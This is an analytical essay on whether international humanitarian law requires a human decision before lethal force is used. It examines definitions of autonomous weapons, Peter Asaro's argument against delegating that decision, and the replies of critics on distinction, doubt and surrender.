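# Whether international humanitarian law requires a human decision to use lethal force

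## The rules on attacks and the weapons in question

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, is the treaties and customary rules that govern how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It binds both sides, whoever started the war. It protects people who take no part in the fighting, above all civilians, and people who are no longer fighting. A soldier who has surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or lost consciousness from his wounds is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack him. Soldiers who are still fighting have much less protection, mainly limits on the weapons and methods that the enemy may use against them.

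In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that these rules already presuppose human judgement, so nobody may delegate the decision to start using lethal force to an automated process. Governments began debating the subject in 2013, and the debate later moved to a Group of Governmental Experts under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, their study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that states and experts still disagreed about how far the existing rules limit such weapons and how much human involvement the rules require.

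### What the law requires of an attack

The main rules on targeting stand in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and some other military powers never ratified it, but much of it binds them anyway as custom, meaning law that grows out of what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. Five articles matter most here:

- Article 48 obliges the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.
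- Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Defensive fire therefore falls under the same rules as a bombing raid.
- Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, and it counts disproportionate ones among them.
- Article 52 protects civilian objects. It defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.
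- Article 57 lists the precautions that an attacker must take. Some of them fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher is parked beside an apartment block where families are at home, and an opposing commander wants to destroy the launcher.

The rule of distinction governs whom and what an attacker may target. A rocket launcher is a military objective by its nature. An apartment block is a civilian object, though it could become a military objective through use, for instance if the launcher's crew stored rockets in the basement. The crew are combatants, and the attacker may target them until they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. A resident who carries rockets out to the launcher is directly participating in hostilities and loses his protection from attack while he does so. Whether the attacker may target the block, the crew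 or the resident can therefore change within minutes.

Even when the target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. A commander may therefore be allowed to strike a launcher in a residential area even if he expects some residents to be hurt. The treaty sets no numerical limit on civilian harm. Whether the harm is excessive depends on what the launcher is about to do, how many people are indoors and what the commander could have known beforehand.

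Precautions in attack are duties that govern how the commander carries out the attack. He must do what is feasible to verify that the truck is a launcher. He must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm down, which might mean using a smaller warhead or waiting until the truck drives off. He must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear after he has given the order that the truck is not a launcher, or that a crowd has gathered around it.

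Military necessity is a more general principle and has no article of its own among these five. It permits the force needed to defeat the enemy, within the law, and rules out force that serves no military purpose. If the crew has fled and the launcher is already destroyed, necessity does not justify firing another missile. Because the force must also be lawful, the commander cannot excuse flattening the block by saying that it helped him win.

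### Which weapons count as autonomous

Weapons are usually defined as autonomous if a device, rather than a person, picks the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, covers any weapon that, once activated, can pick and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group, noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the edit changes little.

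The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL and helps states to interpret it, works with nearly the same idea. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, describes weapons that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The weapon's sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radio emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a general description stored in the device, called the target profile. The profile might consist of the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, or the speed and direction of an incoming object.

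A commander who watches the launcher on a drone's camera and fires a missile at it has chosen a specific target. If he instead programs a munition with the shape and heat signature of that type of launcher and releases it to search the district for an hour, he does not know which vehicle, if any, will match that description, where it will be or who will be next to it. The ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues both treat the user's lack of this knowledge as what sets autonomous weapons apart for legal purposes.

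US policy draws the line in the same place. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a particular model. "Fire and forget" homing missiles count as semi-autonomous provided that crews use them in ways that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on, so the category can depend on tactics as well as hardware.

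A drone that flies itself to an area and then waits for a person to pick the target is not an autonomous weapon system under either definition. A decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who formally decides, is not one either, although it raises a related worry about how much the human really decides.

No treaty defines autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call the American definition the most commonly cited but say that none is universally accepted. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) report that the Geneva expert group has agreed on wording for the narrower class of *lethal* autonomous weapons. This wording is close to the American text but covers only systems that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood doubt that the addition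 narrows the class much, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

Some definitions are stricter. British doctrine once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the defence ministry to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon which altered its own workings in the field could never pass the legal reviews that states must carry out, so the definition decides the legal question in advance. This criticism seems too strong, because any computer changes its internal states, and Taddeo and Blanchard's definition does not require a weapon to be able to rewrite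 its own rules. But the warning is sound, because a definition under which every autonomous weapon is unlawful, or under which none exists yet, does not help establish what the law requires. The broad American and ICRC definition avoids both problems, and Lundgren and Wood count Asaro's own definition among those that share its approach.

### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe the human's part with three phrases borrowed from control engineering. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon strikes only when a person initiates the strike. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, it strikes by itself and nobody can intervene.

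The phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are convenient but imprecise, and the US Department of Defense directive defines its categories without them. Its semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to those with a human in the loop. Its definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes those with a human on the loop, which it calls "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". Being able to stop a strike is different from having chosen it, and the usefulness of that ability depends on how much time the supervisor has to intervene.

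NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, reports that a revision of US targeting doctrine approved by the Pentagon in April describes current practice as "human in the loop" and foresees systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". The revision adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but the quoted statement does not specify which decisions are critical. The directive itself may also change, because a presidential memorandum of early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the story.

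### Old and simple devices

Nothing in the definition requires artificial intelligence, and militaries have had weapons that meet it for decades.

Close-in weapon systems are fast-firing guns that defend warships against missiles at short range. An incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so the gun has a mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at targets without a person choosing them. The target profile it uses can be crude, because very few things fly at a warship low, fast and straight. A sailor supervises and can break off the engagement. The US Department of Defense exempts supervised systems from its special senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at materiel (equipment, not people).

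Loitering munitions circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Only some are autonomous weapon systems. A loitering munition is semi-autonomous if an operator watches the video and picks the target, and autonomous if it dives at anything emitting a particular radar signal, which it can detect with just a radio receiver.

A soldier activates a pressure mine by laying and arming it. Its sensor is a plate, and its target profile is any object heavy enough to set it off. A spring and a detonator can then trigger the explosion without further human action. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Mines fit the American directive's definition well enough, but the clause on what the policy applies to excludes them. Mines have done so much harm to civilians that many states have banned the anti-personnel kind. The law on mines also bears on when an attack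 begins.

Navies and armies have long used weapons that strike without a human decision each time, so the dispute cannot be about artificial intelligence as such. Anyone who reads IHL as requiring a human decision for each strike must account for these weapons. Ship defences are the easier case, since destroying an unmanned missile does not normally kill anyone. Anti-tank mines are harder to account for because they kill soldiers whom nobody picked out, and the law restricts them without banning them altogether.

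Most existing systems raise few legal problems because of how militaries use them. The ICRC finds that they typically attack only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many do not move, and almost all have an operator who can intervene in real time. Mines are again the exception. The rocket launcher is also military by nature, but it stands beside people's homes. The ICRC sees militaries working towards a wider range of targets and situations, with more AI in the targeting process, and the current limits on use do not provide the same assurance there.

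### Three claims that sound alike

"Autonomous weapons cannot satisfy the law of war" can mean at least three things:

1. Current machines cannot comply. They mistake lorries for launchers, or cannot tell that a crew is surrendering.
2. No machine could comply, however good the engineering, because the rules call for a kind of judgement that no device can perform.
3. No machine may decide, even if it complied, because the law reserves the decision for a human being.

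("Comply" is shorthand here for making only those strikes that a lawful attacker could have made. Lawyers disagree about whether IHL addresses weapons at all or only the people who use them.)

The claim that current machines cannot comply with the rules is empirical. Whether it is true can depend on the weapon and on where it is used, such as in a city or at sea, and the answer can change over time. The claim that no machine could ever comply is about the content of the rules, so failures in today's tests do not establish it. People easily move from one claim to the other without noticing. The ICRC, for example, says that using autonomous weapons against people is "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile with distinction, because target profiles are fixed beforehand while people in war behave in endlessly varied ways. That phrase seems to cover both a problem that engineers might reduce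 and one that they could not.

The claim that no machine may decide is separate from both. Someone can expect machines to make fewer mistakes than soldiers and still hold that machines should not make the decision, or can think today's systems unfit for use in cities and have no objection in principle to a better one. Test results cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns what IHL regulates. Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings. On the first, IHL regulates only effects, so militaries may use any combination of humans and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the second, IHL also requires evaluations and judgements by human beings, so lawful results are not enough.

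The ICRC takes the second reading, that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that to machine processes. It would prohibit only those autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and would restrict the rest so tightly that a commander can assess all the possible strikes when activating the weapon. Requiring human judgement therefore does not settle whether a person must judge each strike separately or may judge them in advance. Asaro takes the stricter view that a human must make the determination in each case.

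## Asaro's argument for a duty not to delegate

Asaro (2012) argued for this stricter view in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He claimed that individuals and states have a duty not to give a machine the authority or capability to initiate lethal force unless a human determines "in each and every case" that the force is morally and legally legitimate. The duty applies in peace and war, so it would bind police and prison guards as well as armies. Because it covers capability, a state would apparently breach it by building a weapon that can strike without such a determination, even if nobody ever activated the weapon.

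Three years earlier Asaro had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which called for talks on prohibiting armed autonomous systems. The group later declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force in war. According to ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, this was "a new principle", and the group did not claim that any body of law, philosophy or science could prove it. In his own paper, Asaro makes the bolder claim that the principle is already implicit in IHL.

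### What he counts as an autonomous weapon

Asaro calls a weapon autonomous if it can start using lethal force without a "specific, conscious, and deliberate decision" by anyone operating or overseeing it. A commander who releases a munition to search a district for rocket launchers has made a conscious and deliberate decision, but not a specific one, because he has not decided to strike any particular vehicle. The munition is therefore autonomous by Asaro's definition.

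To apply the definition, Asaro uses the "kill chain", the US Air Force's name for the six steps of an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A weapon is autonomous if software does the targeting or engaging independently of direct human control, but not if software only does the finding and tracking. An autonomous weapon system can be spread across several machines, such as a surveillance drone, a computer on another continent and a missile battery somewhere else, if no human intervenes between the drone's image and the missile's launch.

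It is harder to tell whether supervised weapons count as autonomous. Elsewhere in the paper, Asaro defines autonomous weapons as those that work without direct human supervision and direct human involvement in the decision. A gun that fires by itself while a soldier watches might not meet that definition, but it would count under the "specific" wording because the soldier does not decide on each shot. Asaro leaves it to treaty negotiators to include or exempt supervised systems and missile defences, and he accepts that a ban could not cover every use of automation. That is sensible advice for people writing a treaty, but it fits less well with a duty that already holds in each and every case, because no negotiators write the exceptions to a rule implicit in existing law.

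### The argument in five steps

Asaro does not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Killing a person in war is permissible only if the killing is not arbitrary.
2. IHL prevents arbitrary killing by requiring attackers to interpret its rules in each situation and to consider deliberately the lives at stake.
3. Only a responsible human being can do this interpreting and considering.
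4. Someone who holds the authority to kill may pass it only to another responsible agent, and a machine is not one.
5. So a human must decide whether to use lethal force in each and every case.

Asaro does not define "arbitrary". The word comes from human rights law, where the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that this prohibition still applies in war, but that IHL determines which killings in war are arbitrary. If so, the prohibition adds nothing to what IHL requires of attackers, and Asaro's argument depends on whether IHL itself demands human deliberation.

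Asaro's main evidence that the law requires a human decision is how much interpretation its rules need. He takes the case of civilians who directly participate in hostilities, which the ICRC's guidance identifies by three tests: how much harm the act is likely to do, how directly it causes that harm, and whether the person means it to help one side against the other. Suppose a resident of the apartment block carries a crate of rockets out of the basement. He might be supplying the launcher's crew, or he might be getting explosives away from his children. To tell which, an observer has to understand the man's situation and intentions. Asaro points out that the ICRC calls these tests guidance rather than rules, because they are meant to help a moral agent through several layers of judgement.

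Asaro also thinks that IHL requires more than interpretation. On his account, it obliges combatants to deliberate about the loss of life and property that each course of action might cause, rather than prescribing a calculation.

The premise about authority comes from how armies work. A commander can hand a decision down to a subordinate, but the subordinate is then responsible too, and the commander has to oversee him. Asaro infers that nobody can hand the decision to a machine, since a machine is not responsible for anything. (Some lawyers deny that a soldier delegates a decision to his weapon at all.)

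Even if all four premises are true, Asaro's conclusion seems to go further than they support. A commander might study the district, find out which vehicles use the road, and release the munition for ten minutes at an hour when the street is empty. He would have interpreted the rules and considered the lives at stake, and he would be responsible. To require a human decision "in each and every case", Asaro needs a further premise, that such advance judgement is not enough, and he doesn't argue for it separately. He does add that the human who decides must have enough time, training and information, so merely pressing a button would not satisfy him.

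It is also unclear how much of this Asaro takes to be law already. In the paper's abstract, he describes the requirement of human judgement as implicit in the existing principles. In the body, he calls human review a moral requirement and, "in many important instances", a legal one. Near the end he writes that killing without human reason, judgement and compassion "should be illegal", which suggests that the law does not yet forbid it. He may mean that a treaty should spell out a rule that is now only implicit, since he describes a ban as a way to clarify and codify the law. But he still does not say in which instances the law does not already require human review.

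### Could a machine decide well, and should it decide at all?

Some roboticists propose treating the soldier and the robot as black boxes and calling whichever breaks IHL less often the more ethical. Asaro objects that this confuses the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard with the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He thinks that unless the moral question can be settled in principle, everyone will have to wait and see what programmers can develop.

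Asaro is also suspicious of the comparison because programmers often succeed by reducing a complex skill to a specific task, and people then redefine the skill as the task. He does not much mind if this happens to "intelligence", but he objects to redefining what it means to be moral to accommodate a weapon.

On the moral question, Asaro himself holds that in matters of justice "no measure of performance" would make an automated system an acceptable replacement for a human, and he applies the same standard to weapons. Even a process "measurably better than human performance" must undergo human review before it may initiate lethal force. If someone builds such a machine, it should advise the soldier. Test results therefore cannot refute the argument, but Asaro has to maintain it even when human review leads to more deaths.

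Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, raises such cases against Asaro. An officer fighting a just war needs to capture a position, but she expects the only soldiers available to attack civilians. She could instead send autonomous weapons that distinguish combatants from civilians very accurately. Kahn thinks she may send the weapons, and that she must if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians. He would say the same even if she had disciplined soldiers to send, as long as the weapons were even more accurate and nothing else counted against using them. Kahn grants, for the sake of argument, that killing people by machine expresses contempt for them, but he considers this a lesser wrong than failing to protect civilians' lives. He also admits that in 2022 there were few if any settings in which one could expect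 autonomous weapons to do consistently better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers.

Asaro can partly answer Kahn's cases. If the officer can review each strike over a radio link, she gets the machine's accuracy and keeps the human decision. Kahn rules this out only by stipulating that the weapons operate without meaningful human control. His cases do count against Asaro's view when review is impossible, for example because the enemy is jamming the link. On that view, the officer must then send the bad soldiers or give up the position, and more civilians may die either way. Most of us accept a similar trade-off when we say that a state should not imprison people without trial, even if doing so would reduce crime. But Asaro himself describes the ultimate goal of IHL as protecting those who take no part in the fighting, so he needs a good reason to read the law in a way that could leave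 them less protected.

### Why justice needs a human, according to Asaro

Asaro draws his reason from how courts work. No law anticipates every case, so legal systems rely on judges, lawyers, witnesses and juries to work out how abstract rules fit concrete events. He takes the right to due process to be, in essence, the right to have this deliberation done in a publicly accountable way. A person with that right can question a rule or whether it suits their case, and can appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". Asaro argues that if a computer program replaced the judge and jury, the person would lose this right even if the program made fewer mistakes.

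Asaro defends this with two claims. The first is that human judgement is superior to any conceivable computational system. The second, deeper claim is that human judgement is *constitutive* of justice, meaning that it is part of what justice is. Suppose a program could predict every jury's verdict without error. A court that replaced its jurors with the program would reach the same verdicts, but nobody would have had a trial by jury, because a trial by jury is a judgement by one's fellow citizens. If justice in general requires human judgement in the same way, better software cannot remove that requirement.

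Asaro then extends the point from courts to all state agents who make determinations about an individual's human rights. A soldier who decides to kill someone is making a determination about that person's right to life, so Asaro concludes that the soldier must also be human.

### Enemy soldiers get no hearing

The trouble with this extension is that enemy soldiers have no right to due process before an attack. IHL lets an attacker target combatants because of their status. The attacker may kill the launcher's crew in their sleep, without warning and without evidence of what each of them has done. Even a conscript who has never fired a shot has no opportunity to question the rule or appeal to anyone's understanding. This is also true when the attacker is a human pilot, so using an autonomous weapon does not deprive the conscript of a hearing.

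Human rights law governs policing, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) note in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* that it has no notion of a legitimate object of attack or of collateral damage. It allows killing only as an exception under very strict conditions, so a police officer who kills needs a reason specific to that person at that moment. The due process argument is therefore much stronger against an armed riot-control robot than against a weapon on a battlefield, which is awkward for Asaro because he wrote mainly about IHL.

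Asaro could instead base his argument on the people whose status is in doubt or who are not targets. When an attacker decides whether the man with the crate is directly participating in hostilities, he judges that man's conduct, somewhat as a court would. The families in the apartment block get no hearing either, and the commander's deliberation is the only consideration anyone will give them before the missile lands. The law plausibly owes these people careful judgement. But Asaro's argument for requiring humans was about a public and contestable process, which this is not, so he cannot simply assume that humans must make this judgement too.

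Amoroso and Tamburrini's reading of Asaro avoids the problem. They distinguish his argument from that of Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns starts from the target's right to be treated as a complete and unique human being, who can at least hope that the person on the other side will relent. Asaro, on their reading, starts from the attacker's duty. An attacker could owe it to himself, to his office or to humanity to reach a considered decision before killing, even when the victim has no right to demand one.

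Amoroso and Tamburrini appeal to human dignity to show that the considered decision must also be a human one. They take from Human Rights Watch the idea that only human decision-makers fully appreciate the value of an individual life and the significance of its loss. Asaro barely mentions dignity. The addition fills a gap in the argument, but it also changes what kind of argument it is, because the articles on targeting do not mention dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard dignity as a foundational value of both IHL and human rights law, but someone would still have to explain how such a general value produces a rule about who decides on a strike. They acknowledge that the argument does not apply to attacks on uninhabited installations or other machines.

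### The exchange with Anderson and Waxman

Asaro was partly answering Anderson and Waxman (2012), two American law professors who had argued in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* that lethal autonomous machines would inevitably reach the battlefield in small steps. Better sensors and computers would make the machines possible, and militaries would want them because operations were speeding up and there was political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians. In one of their examples, a small armed robot scouts ahead of peacekeepers in a city with snipers. At first it alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot initiates the attack and the operator can only veto it. Then it becomes clear that an enemy could jam or hack the radio link, and one response is to cut the link and leave the robot to its own programming. Anderson and Waxman considered ban treaties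 "unworkable as well as ethically questionable" because the change would be gradual and some of the weapons would be precise enough to spare civilians.

Asaro disputes the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. The light bulb seems inevitable in hindsight, he writes, but it spread only because others also built power utilities and many electrical appliances. Electric cars had existed for a century by 2012, yet few people thought a general switch to them was inevitable. Militaries could already build crude autonomous weapons, but they might still choose not to adopt them, and there was no agreed way to measure whether such weapons met the standards of IHL. He also thinks the prediction is harmful, because people who assume a weapon is coming stop asking whether it is acceptable. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate them, but made them harder to manufacture profitably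 and harder to use without repercussions.

On gradual development, Asaro accuses Anderson and Waxman of inverting the slippery slope argument. The usual worry is that a series of acceptable steps leads to an unacceptable outcome. He reads them as saying that the outcome must be acceptable because each step was. He would set a fixed limit by requiring that a human be meaningfully involved in deciding whether to use lethal force in each case.

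This reading seems unfair. Anderson and Waxman describe a weapon that shoots at anyone who is firing, without regard for nearby civilians, and say that the United States would not consider it legal. They wanted to regulate such weapons as they emerged, not to approve them all. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay written after the first US directive of November 2012, they add that their prediction is "not a veiled threat". They expect genuine autonomy to remain rare for the foreseeable future. They object to a ban mainly because it might prevent militaries from developing automation that would harm fewer civilians.

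The prediction has held up fairly well. The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI initiating actions "with human monitoring", which resembles the stage at which the scout robot's operator can only veto. But this does not show that the weapons are lawful. IHL forbids pillage even though some soldiers will probably always loot.

Their disagreement about the moral principle matters more. In a passage that Asaro quotes, Anderson and Waxman say it is difficult to address the objection that removing the human moral agent from the firing loop is simply wrong, because the objection offers no argument beyond a principle that "one either accepts or does not". Asaro replies that the principle is implicit in rules written for human agents and in the structure of law and due process, which require a human as a *legal* agent whether or not morality also requires one. If he is right,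 any state bound by IHL has already accepted the principle and cannot treat it as optional. Otherwise, Anderson and Waxman described the principle accurately, and it has the same standing as the new one that ICRAC declared.

### From "the rules need interpretation" to "only humans may interpret them"

Asaro's argument depends on a step he takes rather quickly, from the claim that the rules on attacks need interpretation to the claim that the interpreter has to be human. Hardly anyone in this debate denies the first claim, but the second does not follow from it.

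One way to close the gap is to argue that machines cannot interpret rules, but this is the most dated part of the paper. Asaro writes that even "artificially intelligent" weapons must be pre-programmed and will at best have very limited abilities to learn and adapt. In a footnote, he describes all such systems as following almost entirely fixed instructions. He contrasts IHL with chess, which computers mastered because its rules leave nothing to interpret, and states that no known computational system can weigh incompatible legal perspectives and draw insight from them.

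That was a fair description in 2012. Today's systems learn much of their behaviour from data, and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) can set out competing readings of Article 51 with arguments for each. This does not show that any system can apply Article 51 reliably to a blurry video of a man with a crate. But anyone who still claims that machines cannot interpret the rules has to show it with current systems. Asaro's remark that human review is technologically necessary for the foreseeable future needs the same support. His broader claim that human judgement surpasses any *conceivable* computational system does not depend on the technology of the time, but he offers no proof of it.

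The other premises depend much less on the state of technology. Killing must not be arbitrary, whatever computers can do, and the rules need interpretation no matter who applies them. A court could not put a machine on trial, even one that interpreted the rules superbly.

Asaro also argues that the drafters wrote IHL for human beings and assumed that combatants would be human. They surely did, but in 1977 they had no reason to assume anything else, and their assumption is not a legal requirement. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, by contrast, expressly requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and defines a driver as a person, and states later added an article to accommodate automated driving. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I presupposes that people decide on attacks, since it refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But it does not say that they must decide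 on each strike, and the commander who releases the munition has also decided upon an attack.

The remaining claim is that human judgement is constitutive of justice. It is the best candidate, because no improvement in software could refute it. But it concerns courts, and applying the targeting rules lacks most of the features of a trial that made the claim convincing.

The division of labour in armies also weakens the comparison with judges. MacIntosh (2017) argues that robots raise few new philosophical problems beyond the limits of the technology at a given time, because people have long delegated tasks to agents they do not directly control, and morality and law regulate this well. In related work MacIntosh adds that moral labour is divided: judges decide guilt, legislators make laws, and a private has fewer responsibilities than a corporal. Nobody has to master all of morality or law,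 so no robot has to either. On this view, commanders and lawyers could do most of the interpreting beforehand and leave the weapon a narrow job, such as recognising one type of launcher. This is a good reply to the idea that a weapon would need the full abilities of a judge, but it answers Asaro's point about authority less well, since a private with a narrow job is still responsible for how he does it and may notice that his orders no longer fit the situation.

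Asaro could still rely on the duty to consider the lives at stake, which he also finds in IHL. A machine might classify everyone correctly without considering anyone's life. But it is doubtful that IHL requires any particular state of mind here, even from people. A commander might correctly judge that a strike on the launcher is proportionate, take every feasible precaution, and feel nothing for the families next door. He may be a bad man, but it is hard to identify an article he has violated.

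## Distinction: telling who and what may be attacked

Asaro thinks distinction only appears to be the easiest of his three principles for a machine to satisfy. It appears so because image-recognition software already tells one kind of thing from another. It is tempting, he writes, to believe that distinction is "like a sorting rule", with some rule, however complex, that classes each person as either a civilian or a combatant. He notes that writers on autonomous weapons tend to call the principle "discrimination", which in psychology and AI names a classification task. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman similarly argued, in a briefing paper for one of the UN's expert meetings, that military rules, unlike the rules in a computer program, always need interpretation in a specific situation.

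Telling who may be attacked could be hard because the relevant facts are difficult to observe, or because someone must interpret the law before applying it to those facts. Better sensors would help only with the first problem. Asaro seems to have both in mind. The ICRC is more optimistic, and writes in the guidance he quotes that its three tests for direct participation in hostilities together "permit a reliable distinction" between participation and other civilian activities during a war.

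### A civilian steals weapons from a base

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during an armed conflict. The three tests determine whether soldiers may attack him as a participant in hostilities.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. Losing ten crates of rifles probably harms the garrison's capacity and losing one old pistol probably doesn't, but the test doesn't set a number of rifles at which the answer changes.

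Direct causation requires the act to cause the harm in one step, or to be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. The garrison loses its rifles as soon as the thief drives away, which is one step. If the harm is instead insurgents shooting soldiers with these rifles next month, the theft looks too remote, because somebody still has to deliver the rifles and fire them. The theft would then count only if it were an integral part of a particular planned attack.

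Belligerent nexus requires that the act be specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. A thief who is taking the rifles to the enemy meets this test, so soldiers may attack him for as long as his participation lasts. A thief who wants to sell them for his own profit keeps his protection, even if his actions look the same.

So even a sharp video of the theft cannot settle the man's status. An intelligence officer might settle it if she has intercepted his phone calls or knows that rifles from the base keep turning up in the local market. A guard could shout at him and see how he reacts. This supports Asaro's point that applying the tests requires understanding the wider situation. But it doesn't show that the understanding has to be human, since a drone pilot who sees only the video has the same problem as the software.

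A weapon could also avoid the tests by attacking only on a narrow trigger that protected people hardly ever meet. It would not have to sort the whole population correctly, because distinction forbids attacks on protected people but doesn't require attacks on everyone who has lost protection. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) describes something like this for conflicts in which fighters wear no uniform. The weapon would not fire until someone used arms against friendly troops or civilians. It would treat lookouts, people carrying supplies and people phoning in targets for mortars as civilians unless it had conclusive evidence, even though all of them may be direct participants.

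Wood thinks such a weapon would be unlikely to hit protected people, but it could hit some. Under the ICRC's guidance, harm caused in self-defence against unlawful violence generally lacks belligerent nexus. A father who fires at soldiers who have come to murder his family is therefore not participating in hostilities, but the weapon would kill him. Such cases are presumably rare, and a soldier across the street might make the same mistake. The narrow trigger seems a fairly good answer to the difficulty of the three tests, provided an army is willing to ignore many lawful targets.

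### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is in doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt at all did, almost no attack would be lawful. The ICRC says attackers should ask whether there are sufficient indicators in the particular situation to warrant an attack.

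Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, an article on the law of autonomous weapons, argue that militaries can set a threshold of doubt above which a machine will not attack. Recognition software commonly gives each detection a confidence score. For example, a user could allow the weapon to fire only at scores above 0.99 in a town and above 0.9 in a trench system.

This would deal with some kinds of doubt, but a score only measures how well something matches what the developers trained the software to find. The software might give a score of 99.9% that the thief is a man carrying rifles, with no information about why he is carrying them. Scores can also be badly wrong in a country where people wear different clothes and use different tools from those in the training data. And whoever chooses the figure of 0.99 is interpreting Article 50 for everyone the weapon will meet, so a human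 still applies the rule, but in advance and to all of those people at once.

### Surrender and wounds

A weapon can find soldiers more easily when they wear uniforms. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests a crude method of looking for a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But the soldier may have dropped the firearm, left cover and put his hands up. The weapon then has to recognise that he is surrendering, which is much harder than identifying him as a soldier. Sparrow, a philosopher who helped to found ICRAC, writes about the ethics of such weapons rather than their legality.

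He argues that recognising surrender depends fundamentally on recognising intentions. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting, to put himself in the enemy's hands, and to signal this so plainly that missing it would be negligent. The signals vary between countries and between kinds of unit, and some are fake. Feigning surrender is a form of perfidy, which means exploiting the enemy's respect for the law to gain a military advantage. Troops could easily fool a weapon that treated every signal as genuine by putting their hands up whenever it came near and fighting on once it had gone.

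States disagree even about what a white flag means. The ICRC reports that Belgium and France are among those that take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States are among those that take it as a wish to negotiate. It adds that a sensor might be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down his rifle from one about to shoulder it.

Wood replies that the law doesn't require attackers to read minds. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the soldier has to make that intention clear. The recognised ways of doing this, such as laying down arms and raising one's hands, also leave the soldier less able to fight. Wood maintains that machines can reliably recognise these actions and that some already do.

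He is right about the text, and his reading answers much of what Sparrow says about intentions. But a gesture may be clear to any soldier and still be unlike anything in the software's training data. Article 41 also protects a person who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*. It would be odd if a state could reduce this protection by sending a device that recognises less than a soldier would.

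Wood compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and see who has dropped his weapon, with a pilot strafing the same trench, who can't. Under IHL, people are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they act, so more is expected of the infantryman. A wounded soldier is protected only if he is unable to defend himself because of the wound and abstains from hostile acts. Wood concludes that what an autonomous weapon has to detect depends on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

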